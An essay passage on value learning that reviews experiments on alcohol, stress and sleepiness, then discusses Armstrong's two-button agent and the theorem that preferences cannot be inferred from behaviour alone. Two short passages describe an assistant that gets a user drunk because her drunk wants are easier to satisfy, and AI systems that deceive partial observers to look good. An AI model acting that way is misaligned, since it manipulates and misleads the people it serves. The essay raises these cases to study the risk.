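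If alcohol brings out a second evaluator, either its preferences differ from person to person, or the experiments are too small and too different from one another to identify them. Even if the group averages agreed, they could not show whether a second evaluator exists. Experimenters would need to compare choices made by the same person.

### The same people in three states

Bedi and Burghart (2018), in *Is utility maximization compromised by acute intoxication with THC or MDMA?*, made such a comparison with two other drugs: THC, the main psychoactive component of cannabis, and MDMA, the main one in ecstasy. According to *This is your rationality on drugs* (2022), 15 people came to the laboratory three times, a week apart, and took THC, MDMA and a placebo in random order, one on each visit. On each visit they were given 11 budgets with different prices, and for each budget they chose a combination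 of cash and "social time", which was access to their phones and social media later in the seven-hour session.

Nearly all the choices satisfied GARP. Afriat's index fell below 0.999 in only three of 43 cases, and its average did not differ significantly between the drugs and the placebo. With 15 people, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but nearly perfect scores under both drugs leave little room for one. Some of the scores may have been easy to achieve, because anyone who took all the cash at every price would have passed, as would the woman who spends everything on drink.

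Because the same people chose in all three states, this experiment comes much closer than the bar study to showing whether one person can have two rankings. But Bedi and Burghart scored the sessions separately and compared the averages. Someone who cared mainly about cash on placebo and mainly about her phone on MDMA would have scored close to 1 each time. To detect the change, an economist would have to test her 33 choices as one set.

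### A pooled test for drinkers

No study of alcohol appears to have run a pooled test of this kind. It would need people to make choices at many different prices in several sessions, some sober and some drunk. At least two sessions should be sober, because people contradict themselves from one week to the next even without alcohol. Pooling also makes violations more likely because it adds choices. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* applies GARP to 21 moral scenarios, and its simulations show that one person can make up to 152 violations and that avoiding them gets harder as scenarios are added. The test should therefore compare a sober session pooled with a drunk session against two sober sessions pooled together. If a person has one ranking when sober and another when drunk, the mixed pair should contain more violations. A pair of drunk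 sessions would show how much of the excess comes from alcohol making her choices more erratic.

Timing matters as well. If a drunk person chooses more sliders and eats them at once, she may simply enjoy sliders more when she is drunk. Her choices would violate GARP when pooled, although one state-dependent utility function fits them all. The experimenter can rule this out by delivering every bundle on a later day, when the person will be sober, whatever her state when she chose. With delivery fixed in this way, the four explanations of a reversal lead to different expectations:

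| Explanation | Drunk choices alone | Pooled, consumed at once | Pooled, consumed later when sober |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink adds noise | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| State-dependent utility | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| A steady error when drunk | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| A second evaluator | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

The last two rows are the same, so even this experiment could not distinguish between the one-evaluator and several-evaluators views. A drunk person who always overestimates how much she will enjoy sliders the next day makes the same mistake in every choice, so her choices are consistent with one another. Projection bias could cause this mistake. To distinguish such a mistake from a change in her standards, the experimenter would also have to check her forecasts, as in the snack example.

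A negative result would be easier to interpret. If a person's sober and drunk choices together satisfied GARP, at prices that gave her plenty of chances to violate it, one utility function would explain them all, and there would be no reason to give her a second evaluator for those goods. Bedi and Burghart's participants have already made the choices needed to check this for cash and phone time, so the check would require only a new calculation on the pooled choices.

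### Moral judgement after drinking

A drinker's choices about food or money may change because alcohol changes how much those outcomes benefit her. Such state-dependent utility is a less plausible explanation in moral dilemmas. When someone judges whether it is right to kill one stranger to save five, she will not consume either outcome, and her blood alcohol does not change what the strangers' lives are worth. If her answer reversed when she was drunk, state-dependent utility would therefore be hard to use as an explanation.

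In 2015, Aaron Duke and Laurent Bègue reported that drunker people gave more utilitarian answers, meaning they were more willing to accept a harm for a greater total good. *The Drunk Utilitarian Revisited* (Paruzel-Czachura, Pypno and colleagues, 2021) describes this study and the experiments that followed it. Duke and Bègue measured the blood alcohol of customers in French bars with a breathalyzer and asked them about two versions of a story in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch version, a person can divert the trolley to another track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge version, the person can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge to his death.

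Among 61 customers, those with more alcohol in their blood were more willing to push the man (r = 0.29). The correlation for the switch was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.17). In a second study of 42 customers, blood alcohol again correlated with willingness to push (r = 0.32), and self-reported good mood and loss of inhibition did not explain the correlation. In each study, blood alcohol accounted for about a tenth of the variation between people's answers about pushing the man. The finding puzzled psychologists, because a leading theory holds that people must suppress an emotional reaction before they can accept such a sacrifice, and alcohol should make that harder.

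Karina Arutyunova and colleagues (2017) gave 40 volunteers a longer set of dilemmas twice, once after they drank juice with vodka and once after juice with water. This design is the most relevant to the two views because the same people judged in both states. Their answers did not differ significantly. Kathryn Francis and colleagues (2019) randomly gave 48 psychology students a placebo, a low dose of alcohol or a dose twice as high, and also found no significant difference. The doses in both experiments were modest, and in many countries the participants could still have driven legally.

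Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues used a higher dose and many more people. Of the 329 participants in the final sample, 106 drank alcohol, 109 drank juice and knew it, and 114 drank juice that the experimenters had sprayed with alcohol and described as alcoholic. Everyone watched 51 minutes of travel films while the alcohol took effect. Kara-Yakoubian (2023) reports in *New study casts doubt on the “drunk utilitarian” phenomenon* that blood alcohol in the alcohol group averaged 0.69 per mille.

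Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues also tried to separate motives that trolley stories don't distinguish. A drunk person might push the man because she cares more about the number of lives saved, cares less about the norm against killing, or is readier to act. Participants therefore answered 48 dilemmas, consisting of 12 stories in four versions each. The versions varied whether acting would do more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbade or required the action. The experimenters used the answers to estimate each person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and general reluctance to act. They expected alcohol to lower all three.

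Alcohol had no significant effect on any of them, or on the two trolley stories. The groups came closest to differing in their overall answers to the trolley stories (p = 0.065). If Duke and Bègue were right, alcohol should have changed answers to the footbridge version more than answers to the switch version, but there was little sign of that (p = 0.21). A questionnaire about utilitarian principles gave a marginal result (p = 0.049), which came mainly from the placebo group, and no two groups differed significantly on it.

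Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues suggest that the correlations in the French bars may arise because people who drink heavily care less about harming themselves or others, whether or not they are drunk. Similarly, the women in the New York bar may already have been bold before they drank. In both cases, drunker customers differed from more sober ones, but laboratory experiments that gave people alcohol did not reproduce the difference.

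The experiments do not rule out an effect at higher doses. The average alcohol level, 0.69 per mille, was below the New York driving limit of 0.8, while Burghart and colleagues tested people well above it. Participants may also have answered after their alcohol levels had peaked, and they drank alone in a laboratory instead of with friends.

The study ended with a set of reasoning puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, so solving them takes reflection. The placebo group scored better than the group who knew they had drunk only juice (p = 0.017). The alcohol group also scored better than the juice group, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.083). Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues think people who believed they had drunk alcohol tried harder. If so, drinkers in these experiments may be more careful than drinkers at a party, and the consistent choices in the New York bar could partly reflect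 the effort of taking a test. This explanation is uncertain, though, because about two thirds of the placebo group correctly guessed afterwards that they had received a placebo, and only 24% thought they had drunk alcohol.

None of the three experiments found evidence that moderate drinking gives people a second moral standard. But they compared averages, which can stay the same while individuals change their minds. If alcohol made ten of Arutyunova's 40 volunteers more willing to push the man and ten others less willing by the same amount, the average would not change. The volunteers' ratings of single dilemmas are also poorly suited to a GARP test, which needs choices from overlapping sets of options. The method in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* supplies such choices. In each scenario, participants pick the solution that feels most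 right from the set available, which shows that they prefer it to the others in the set. If people went through the scenarios twice sober and once drunk, an experimenter could test whether any individual's drunk choices contradicted their sober ones more often than the choices from their two sober sessions contradicted each other.

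## Stress and fatigue: changed preferences or noisier choices

Stress and tiredness are more common than drunkenness, and people often blame carelessness for the choices they make in these states. A woman who says she was too exhausted to think is claiming that she applied her usual ranking badly, but she may have ranked the options differently at the time. The difference matters for value learning because collecting more answers will average out careless mistakes but not a changed ranking.

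### Why one pair of options is not enough

Suppose she often chooses between sparkling water and beer. On calm days the water is worth more to her, but she does not choose it every time. A standard model of noisy choice gives the probability that she chooses the beer as

1 / (1 + exp(Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the water's lead over the beer in utility and σ is the amount of noise. If Δ is 2 and σ is 1, she chooses the beer 12% of the time. On stressful days she chooses it 27% of the time. Perhaps beer is then worth 1 unit more to her, which cuts the water's lead to 1. Or perhaps both drinks are worth what they always were and the noise has doubled. Either way Δ/σ is 1, so no number of choices between these two drinks can tell us which explanation is right.

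Choices between other drinks can. The table shows how often she would choose the alcoholic drink in three pairs:

| Pair | Calm | Stressed, alcohol worth 1 unit more | Stressed, noise doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water worth 2 more than beer | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| Lemonade and cider worth the same | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Wine worth 2 more than cola | 88% | 95% | 73% |

If stress makes alcohol worth more to a person, she chooses it more often in every pair that offers it. If stress instead makes her choices noisier, they move towards an even split, so she drinks more beer if she usually rejected it and less wine if she usually chose it.

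Even with many pairs, we cannot tell from a stressed woman's choices whether she cares half as much about what she drinks or cares as much as ever but makes more mistakes. This is because doubling the noise has the same effect in the formula as halving every difference in utility.

### Mistakes that look like courage or caution

Noise can also look like a change in someone's attitude to risk. In *Stress and risk*, Parslow and Rose (2022) used lists of ten choices between two coin tosses. In one list, the safer toss always pays 30 or 50 tokens. The riskier toss pays 5 tokens on heads and, on tails, an amount that rises from 60 to 220 tokens over the list. Anyone who prefers more money to less should switch to the riskier toss once that amount is large enough and then stay with it, so switching back is a mistake.

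Researchers often measure caution by counting safe choices. Suppose a cautious person prefers the safer gamble in nine of ten choices but picks the one she doesn't prefer a tenth of the time. On average she will make 8.2 safe choices and look bolder than she is. A bold person who prefers the safer gamble in only two choices, and makes mistakes at the same rate, will average 2.6 and look more cautious than she is. If stress caused such mistakes, it could appear to make people bolder or more cautious, depending on who took part in the experiment.

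This might help explain why earlier results conflict. Parslow and Rose reviewed 16 experiments on stress and risk. Eight found more risk-taking in at least one group or type of choice, six found more caution in at least one, and 15 found no significant effect in at least one. None of the analyses separated noise from risk preference.

Parslow and Rose measured how stress affected the choices of 194 students in Amsterdam. Half gave a short speech, as if in a job interview, and then did mental arithmetic, both in front of two people in white coats who took notes. The others read a text aloud and counted. The stressed group reported feeling worse and had much higher cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. They made an average of 13.16 safe choices out of 20, compared with 12.67 in the calm group (p = 0.30). They also switched back slightly less often, 1.63 times compared with 1.99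 (p = 0.22).

Parslow and Rose then estimated preference and noise together. They assumed that a sum *x* has utility *x*^*r*, where an *r* below 1 means that a person avoids risk. In one version of their model, *r* was 0.44 for the calm group and 0.41 for the stressed group, and the noise estimates were 0.45 and 0.38. Neither difference was significant. An unplanned analysis suggested that stressed women made more safe choices than calm women (p = 0.038), but this difference was no longer significant when they allowed for noise.

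The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.47, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. It could easily have missed a smaller effect. Only about half of the stressed group showed the usual rise in cortisol, which would also have made an effect harder to find.

### Ice water and stress hormones

Testing choices against GARP is another way to check for noise, since people who make more mistakes should contradict themselves more often. In an experiment at Tilburg University, 56 participants put a hand in ice-cold water for 90 seconds, or for as long as they could bear it, and 44 put a hand in warm water. Twenty minutes later, cortisol in the ice-water group was 47% above its starting level. All participants then made 50 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that only one account would pay out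 and that each was equally likely to do so. The rate at which points could be moved between the accounts varied from choice to choice.

The ice-water group scored 0.95 on Afriat's efficiency index and the warm-water group 0.94. Simulated people who chose at random averaged only 0.64, so the test was not too easy. Stress did not significantly change how much risk participants took either. Because cortisol rises slowly, the experimenters repeated the test with 104 new participants who began choosing as soon as they took their hands out of the water. The groups again did not differ over the 50 choices, though the ice-water group was more consistent in the first 20.

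These results are good evidence that brief physical stress does not make choices much noisier. But each participant, like the drinkers in the New York bar, chose in only one state.

Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025), in *No effect of glucocorticoid and noradrenergic activity on consistency in prosocial choice*, ran the kind of pooled test that is missing for alcohol. Participants took hydrocortisone, which raises cortisol; yohimbine, which increases the release of the stress hormone noradrenaline; both drugs; or a placebo. Everyone made 160 decisions about dividing money with a best friend or a stranger, in one block before taking the pills and three blocks afterwards. The budget and the cost of giving varied. In one decision, for example, a participant had €19 to divide, but her friend received only 50 cents for each euro she gave away.

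The researchers calculated Afriat's index from all four blocks together, so a change in generosity after participants took the pills should have lowered it. The placebo group served as the comparison, as two sober sessions would in a test of alcohol.

Among the 119 participants in the main analysis, the drugs changed neither how much people shared nor how consistent they were. The evidence favoured no drug effect on consistency by about 7.5 to 1. An earlier experiment with the same drugs had found that hydrocortisone made people more generous to those close to them, but Lüpken and colleagues did not reproduce this result. They suggest that their more complicated task may have hidden a subtle effect.

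Raising a hormone also reproduces only part of being stressed. Hydrocortisone sharply raised cortisol, but people who took it reported no more stress than the placebo group. The results for noradrenaline are less certain because a saliva test did not clearly confirm that yohimbine had raised it.

People in every group, including the placebo group, shared less in the last block than in the first. The sessions lasted more than four hours, so tiredness may have made people less generous, but they may also have felt that they had already given enough.

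Lüpken (2025), in *The (In)Stability of Social Preferences*, gives another reason for caution about the result on consistency. Across several experiments, Afriat's index had only poor to moderate reliability, so a person who scored higher than others on one occasion often did not on the next. Most people score near the top, so there is little difference between them to measure. Poor reliability matters less when experimenters compare the averages of randomly assigned groups, but it is a serious problem when the aim is to establish whether one particular person has two rankings, as it would be in value learning.

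The same dissertation describes an experiment in which stress hormones did change choices. After learning how much a rival team had taken from them, participants divided money between themselves, their own team and a fund that helped their team while taking money from the rivals. Cortisol increased cooperation within the team, and noradrenaline increased hostility towards the rivals. More noise would not easily explain this, since the two hormones moved choices in different directions. Stress hormones may therefore change what people favour when they face a threat, but have little effect when people are calmly sharing money with a friend.

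### Stress before the first drink

Dora, Shinn and colleagues studied choices like the woman's between water and beer in *How people decide to consume (more) alcohol when feeling stressed*. In their experiment, 160 regular drinkers rated 60 drinks on a four-point scale and then made 360 choices between an alcoholic and a non-alcoholic drink. Half the participants then drank vodka and orange juice, and the rest drank orange juice and water. Within each half, some listened to a five-minute recording about a stressful event in their own lives, and others to a description of a beach. Everyone then made the 360 choices again.

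The researchers used both choices and response times to separate a shift in preference from careless choice. In their model, a person builds up evidence for one drink or the other and chooses when it reaches a threshold. Stress could lower the threshold, so she decides on less evidence. It could make her less sensitive to the difference between her ratings of the two drinks. Or it could push her towards alcohol by a constant amount, whatever her ratings.

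A lower threshold and lower sensitivity can both make her choices more erratic, and in a simple version of the model, halving either one has the same effect on what she chooses. But she decides faster with a lower threshold and more slowly with lower sensitivity, so response times can distinguish a person who is hurrying from one who is less sensitive to differences between the options.

Stress increased the push towards alcohol and had no clear effect on the threshold or on sensitivity. This matches the column of the table where alcohol becomes worth more. The effect appeared only in people who had not yet had any alcohol, although the researchers had expected it to be stronger in people who were already drunk.

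The choices give weaker support. Among sober participants, stress raised the share of alcoholic choices by 1 to 13 percentage points (95% interval). Dora and colleagues had decided in advance to ignore differences of less than 5 points, so by their rule this result was inconclusive. The effect was clearer when they left out people whose reported stress had not changed as intended. The contrast between sober and drunk participants was also uncertain, because its interval in the model only just excluded zero.

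The ratings were also a poor guide to what participants wanted. Sober, unstressed participants chose the alcoholic drink in 55.9% of the trials in which they had rated the other drink higher, and in 56.1% of those with the full three-point gap. If the ratings had matched their preferences, noise alone could not have pushed these figures above 50%. It is therefore hard to accept Dora and colleagues' conclusion that stress led people to override a preference for the non-alcoholic drink. In the stressed group the share was 61.3%, which is further from an even split, so a shift towards alcohol is still a better explanation than noise.

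A single evaluator could produce such a shift. A stressed person may expect a drink to calm her, which would be state-dependent utility. The experimenters could have tested for this by asking stressed people to choose a drink for a calm evening the following week, but they asked only what people would rather drink at that moment.

The experiment is also relevant to the woman who wants to stop at two drinks. If she has come straight from a bad day at work, what she says at six o'clock may lean further towards drinking than it would after a quiet day, even though she is sober. Her assistant could therefore be wrong to treat it as her settled view.

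### Sleepiness

The most useful evidence on tiredness comes from Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2017). *Sleepiness, choice consistency, and risk preferences* randomly assigned people to sessions at times of day that did or did not suit their body clock, so some morning people had to make decisions late at night. Participants divided money between risky assets at different prices. The sleepy group satisfied GARP about as well as the others but chose riskier combinations.

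This looks more like a changed ranking of risks than like carelessness. State-dependent utility doesn't explain it naturally either, since the money would be worth about the same to sleepy people once they had slept. But a consistent error would produce the same pattern, as it would with drunk choices. For example, sleepy people might always underestimate how much they would mind losing.

### Self-control and the parole judges

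In the late 1990s, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, which people use up when they resist temptation. They called the resulting state *ego depletion*. In their best-known experiment, hungry students who had to eat radishes and leave a plate of chocolates alone gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for students who had been allowed the chocolates. Ego depletion is a theory of weakness of will, so it fits the one-evaluator view.

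A 2010 review of published experiments put the average effect of depletion at *d* = 0.62. Two larger projects later found much smaller effects: 0.04 across 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants (Hagger and colleagues, 2016), and 0.06 across 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants (Vohs and colleagues, 2021). With an effect of 0.06, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 52% of the time. Most of the tasks meant to tire people in these two projects lasted only minutes, so we can learn little from them about the end of a ten-hour shift.

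A well-known study of parole judges seemed to show a much larger effect. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined about 1,100 rulings by Israeli judges, who took two meal breaks a day. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have made many decisions fall back on the easy answer of leaving the prisoner where he is. Noise cannot explain a fall to almost zero, because even purely random rulings would grant about half of requests.

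But the judges did not hear cases in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they allowed for this. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that scheduling could produce much of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be refusals, however alert the judges are. Daniël Lakens put the effect at a *d* of about 2 and argued that if hunger or tiredness changed decisions that much, everyone would have noticed long ago. The study is therefore weak evidence that fatigue alters judgement.

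### Discounting tired and stressed answers

These experiments offer little support for treating stressed or tired answers as noisier and giving them less weight, because none of the states studied has been shown to add noise and do nothing else. The strongest evidence for a shift in preference comes from sleepiness, which made people bolder without making them less consistent. There is more tentative evidence that stress shifts preferences in sober drinkers. Stress had no reliable effect on ordinary choices about money, and short periods of self-control had almost no effect on later performance.

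Repetition produced the clearest sign of carelessness. In Dora and colleagues' experiment, people decided faster and less accurately in the second set of 360 choices than in the first, whether or not they were stressed or had been drinking. A learner may therefore get more careful answers by asking fewer questions than by asking whether someone has had a hard day.

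## Armstrong's two-button agent: whether behaviour can reveal how many evaluators there are

The experiments on hunger, alcohol and stress did not settle how many evaluators a person has, partly because they rarely compared one person's judgements across states. Better experiments would make that comparison, but even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation might fit one evaluator, several or none. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this point with an imaginary machine so simple that we can know everything about it.

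### What the machine wants

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent, H, that can only press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). An outsider controls a third button, X. H presses B(0) every turn until the outsider presses X, then switches to B(1). If the outsider presses X again, H goes back to B(0). H shuts off after a large number of turns.

Armstrong asks what H wants. He gives three answers, each in the form of a *reward function*, which scores what an agent does at each step and so does the job of a utility function. Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth:

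| H gets a point for | Points out of 10 | What X does |
|---|---|---|
| Each press of B(0) | 6 | Overrides what H wants |
| Each press of B(1) | 4 | Frees H to do what it wants |
| B(0) before X, B(1) after it | 10 | Changes what H wants |

Armstrong compares X to coercive brain surgery on the first line of the table, to release from annoying social obligations on the second, and to a switch in what gives H pleasure on the third. All three interpretations predict the same ten presses, and their predictions would still match if the outsider pressed X at other times or more often. We already have H's full program, so observing more of H's behaviour would not help us distinguish between them.

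For the woman who plans to stop at two drinks, B(0) is stopping, B(1) is having a third, and X is the alcohol in the first two. Perhaps she wants to stop, and the alcohol makes her have a third anyway. Perhaps she wanted a third drink all along, but at six o'clock she planned to stop because she worried about what her colleagues would say. Or perhaps alcohol changes what she enjoys, and she chooses what she wants both before and after the first two drinks.

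The reward function that gives H all ten points also fits the several-evaluators view. It could describe one evaluator whose tastes depend on X, or two evaluators, one for each button, that take turns controlling the machine. Both accounts of H use the same formula and predict the same presses.

We might try to distinguish them by giving H a way to disable X. An H that cared only about B(0) would use it immediately, while an H whose tastes changed with X would have no reason to. The drinker has such a device, because she can ask the barman to refuse her. But the test works only if H is good at getting what it wants. An H that ignored the device might care only about B(0) but be too poor a planner to realise the device would help.

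### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated this difficulty as a theorem. They split a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns *R* into a *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. The planner contains all her good sense and biases. We can observe her policy but not her planner or reward function, and a pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her if *p*(*R*) equals her policy.

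Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because we can combine it with a planner that produces her actual policy whatever the reward function is. So without assumptions about the planner, we can learn nothing from her behaviour about what she wants. More data cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows her policy perfectly. They add that whatever a machine does on her behalf, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

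Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They then describe three absurd pairs that fit anyone. For the drinker, they would be:

- She wants nothing and follows her policy like a rulebook.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
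- She wants, at each moment, to avoid doing what she does, and always fails.

All three are about as simple as any explanation can be. The shortest program for a compatible pair needs only a few more lines to apply its planner to its reward, which gives her policy, and a few more to turn that policy into any one of the absurd pairs. None of the absurd pairs can therefore be much longer than the shortest compatible pair. This holds in any reasonable programming language, though someone could invent a language that makes a favoured explanation very short.

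A similar argument shows that we can reverse any sensible explanation and still fit the same behaviour. Suppose the drinker wants to stop at two and sometimes fails. We can put a minus sign in front of her reward function, so that she wants the opposite, and another in front of her planner, so that she acts against whatever she wants. The two signs cancel, and her behaviour stays the same. The reversed pair differs in length from the original by only a few symbols, so we can hardly use simplicity to tell whether she wants to stop.

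Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, within and across cultures, about what is irrational, so a sensible pair contains many choices that the behaviour does not determine.

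The ambiguity is more dangerous if a machine can change a person's state. Armstrong and Mindermann add a switch to their model that puts a person under the control of a different reward function, and they give drug injections as one real equivalent. Suppose an assistant assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that what the drinker wants when drunk is what she really wants in that state. If it leaves her sober, she gets 50 units of what she ordinarily wants. If it gets her drunk, she gets 100 units if the hypothesis is true, because her drunk wants are easy to satisfy, and 49.7 units of what she ordinarily wants if it is false. The expected value of getting her drunk is 0.99 × 49.7 + 0.01 × 100 = 50.2, which is more than 50, so the assistant gets her drunk.

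### Replies to the theorem

The unproved step is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible explanation of a person may be long only because people are complicated, and it could still be the shortest program that generates their behaviour. A learner searching for the shortest program would then find it before the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann point to centuries of failed attempts to derive people's wants from their behaviour, but those failures show only that the problem is hard. The objection does not apply to the reversed pair, which is nearly as short as the sensible one, however long that is.

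Rohin Shah, who reposted Armstrong's argument in a series on value learning, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, but he thinks it suggests that other ways of favouring simple explanations would fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann find the same problem with measures that also count computing time. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three absurd pairs, but it would still allow pairs that behave like one of them in some situations and like another in others.

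A broader objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where many theories also fit all the data. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong replies that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it does not matter in practice which we use. Preferences are different because, as he says in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, we ascribe preferences to people in order to satisfy them. Two assistants might predict what the drinker does on Thursdays equally well but ascribe different preferences to the drinker, so one would call a taxi and the other would order a drink.

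Some readers of the original post thought H was too simple to want anything. One compared it to a retractable pen, which writes until someone presses its button. Another suggested that an agent has a reward function only if it predicts the consequences of its actions and picks those that score best. H does not do this, so on that view it wants nothing. People do predict and compare consequences, so it may help to study how they reach their decisions as well as what they decide.

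Armstrong and Mindermann explore this with a poker player called Alice. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, and have judged from his confidence that he will win and be flattered. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand but lead to the same call. If we could see that her calculation used the cards and ignored Bob's confidence, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first need to know which part of her brain represented the cards, and identifying it also requires assumptions.

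A commenter on the post proposed assuming only that people learn. If a small child is repeatedly offered a choice between a cupcake and a cricket, and by the fiftieth time she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, we can infer that she prefers it, even if she ate the cricket at first. The drinker has had hundreds of Thursdays to learn from, so if her sober plans and her drunk choices have both stayed the same, this assumption makes it less likely that either is a mistake. But Nordgren's work on tired and rested people suggests that she may be unable to learn from a state she can no longer imagine.

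All these proposals add what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must already share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Some algorithms assume that people have one particular bias and use that assumption to infer what they want from their behaviour.

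Even an exact model of how people choose may not be enough to identify their reward function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who judge an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. Several reward functions can then fit their choice probabilities exactly, and a system that picks the wrong one may do worse than if it had just tried to look good to them. A drinker who cannot remember the end of the evening is in a similar position when she judges it on Friday.

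### Explaining choices with several rankings

Fifteen years earlier, the economists Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler asked a related question in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002). They asked how many rankings it takes to explain a person's choices if a different ranking can apply to each menu. One ranking is enough if removing other options from a menu never changes what the person picks.

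A diner in their example breaks this rule. Offered steak or chicken, he chooses chicken. Offered steak, chicken or frog's legs, he chooses steak. No single ranking of the dishes fits both choices, but these two do:

| | Best | Middle | Worst | Explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | Steak | Chicken | Frog's legs | Steak from the long menu |
| Ranking B | Frog's legs | Chicken | Steak | Chicken from the short menu |

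The same method works for any choices. Kalai and colleagues prove that *N* − 1 rankings are enough for *N* options. Their proof starts with an option that the person does not choose from the full menu, here chicken. For each other option, it uses a ranking with that option first and chicken second. If she chooses steak, the ranking with steak first explains her choice. If she chooses chicken, at least one option was missing from the menu, and a ranking with a missing option first makes chicken the best of what is left.

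With three options, there are 24 possible patterns of choice from the four menus that offer at least two of them. One ranking can explain only six of these patterns, but two rankings can explain all 24, so nothing the diner ordered could disprove an economist's claim that he had two evaluators.

The claim that someone has only a few rankings is testable because it limits their number, and it becomes easier to refute as the number of options grows. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as *N*, the number of options, increases, the share of choice patterns that fewer than *N* − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. Almost any pattern of choices among a hundred drinks would therefore refute the claim that someone had only two rankings.

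But the smallest number of rankings that can explain a person's choices is not a count of their evaluators. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one simple rule, yet if we describe the wines only by price, explaining that habit takes three rankings for a list of eight wines and four for a list of sixteen. Explaining the choices of a voter who always chooses the middle candidate takes more than 9,400 rankings when there are 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed motives, balanced against each other every time, might explain such a voter better.

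The count can also be too low. Someone who takes the healthiest drink available if it is healthy enough, and otherwise the tastiest, seems to have two evaluators, one for health and one for taste. But a single ranking fits all her choices, with the sufficiently healthy drinks at the top in order of health and the rest below them in order of taste.

In these examples, one ranking decides each case. In other models, all of a person's selves take part in every decision, and a rule combines their preferences. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even when the researcher knows this rule exactly, such models typically rule out no pattern of choices unless she limits the number of selves. They conclude that economists need reliable information about the number of selves, which a person's choices will not provide.

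A model with a fixed number of selves can make predictions. In *Torn between want and should*, Borah and Garg (2020) give a person two selves, one for what she wants to do and one for what she thinks she should do. One self eliminates the worst options, and the other chooses from what remains. Suppose her "should" self does the eliminating and ranks water above beer and beer above whisky, while her "want" self has the reverse ranking. Offered beer or water, she drinks water, because her "should" self rules out beer. If whisky is also available, her "should" self rules out only whisky, and she drinks beer. No single ranking produces both choices, but some behaviour would still contradict the model. Her "should" self settles every choice between two drinks, so she could not choose water over beer, beer over whisky and whisky over water.

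### Reversals that one evaluator can explain

The diner may have only one evaluator. If he infers from frog's legs on the menu that the kitchen is good, he may order steak because he now expects it to be cooked well. One ranking can cover his choices if "steak from a good kitchen" and "steak from an ordinary kitchen" count as different options. Kalai and colleagues note that adding the state of the world to the description of the options can restore rationality.

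State-dependent utility does the same for reversals between states, and without limits it can explain all of them. At six o'clock the drinker gave the two-drink evening 10 and the three-drink evening 6, and at nine she reversed the scores. If we include the time of judging in the description of each evening, we have four outcomes, each with a fixed number. A single function then fits her ratings perfectly, but it only restates them.

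Economists usually avoid this by assuming, as the proposed test for drinkers does, that an outcome's worth may depend on a person's state when she experiences it but not on her state when she chooses it. That is sensible for sliders and dumplings, but less obviously so for other things, since someone may reasonably value a promise more because she made it sober. Deciding what the description of an outcome may include is therefore one of the normative assumptions the theorem requires.

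Even with this restriction, one evaluator can produce many reversals. Philipp Strack and Dmitry Taubinsky (2021) ask when reversals over time are evidence of inconsistency, given that people may be unsure of their future tastes. Suppose a worker choosing next week's snack expects a 70% chance of slightly preferring chocolate, by 1 unit, and a 30% chance of strongly preferring fruit, by 5. Fruit is the better choice in advance because its expected advantage is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 units. On the day, she will switch to chocolate 70% of the time, without having made a mistake or changed her standards.

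This could in principle explain the Amsterdam workers who were full both times and still switched from fruit to chocolate. They would need to have cared much more about the snack on the days they chose fruit, which seems unlikely, but their choices alone do not rule it out. The explanation would fail for someone who knew she would want chocolate every time, because she would then have no reason to choose fruit. Similarly, it is harder to explain a drinker who reverses every Thursday, and knows at six o'clock that she will, than one who reverses on most Thursdays.

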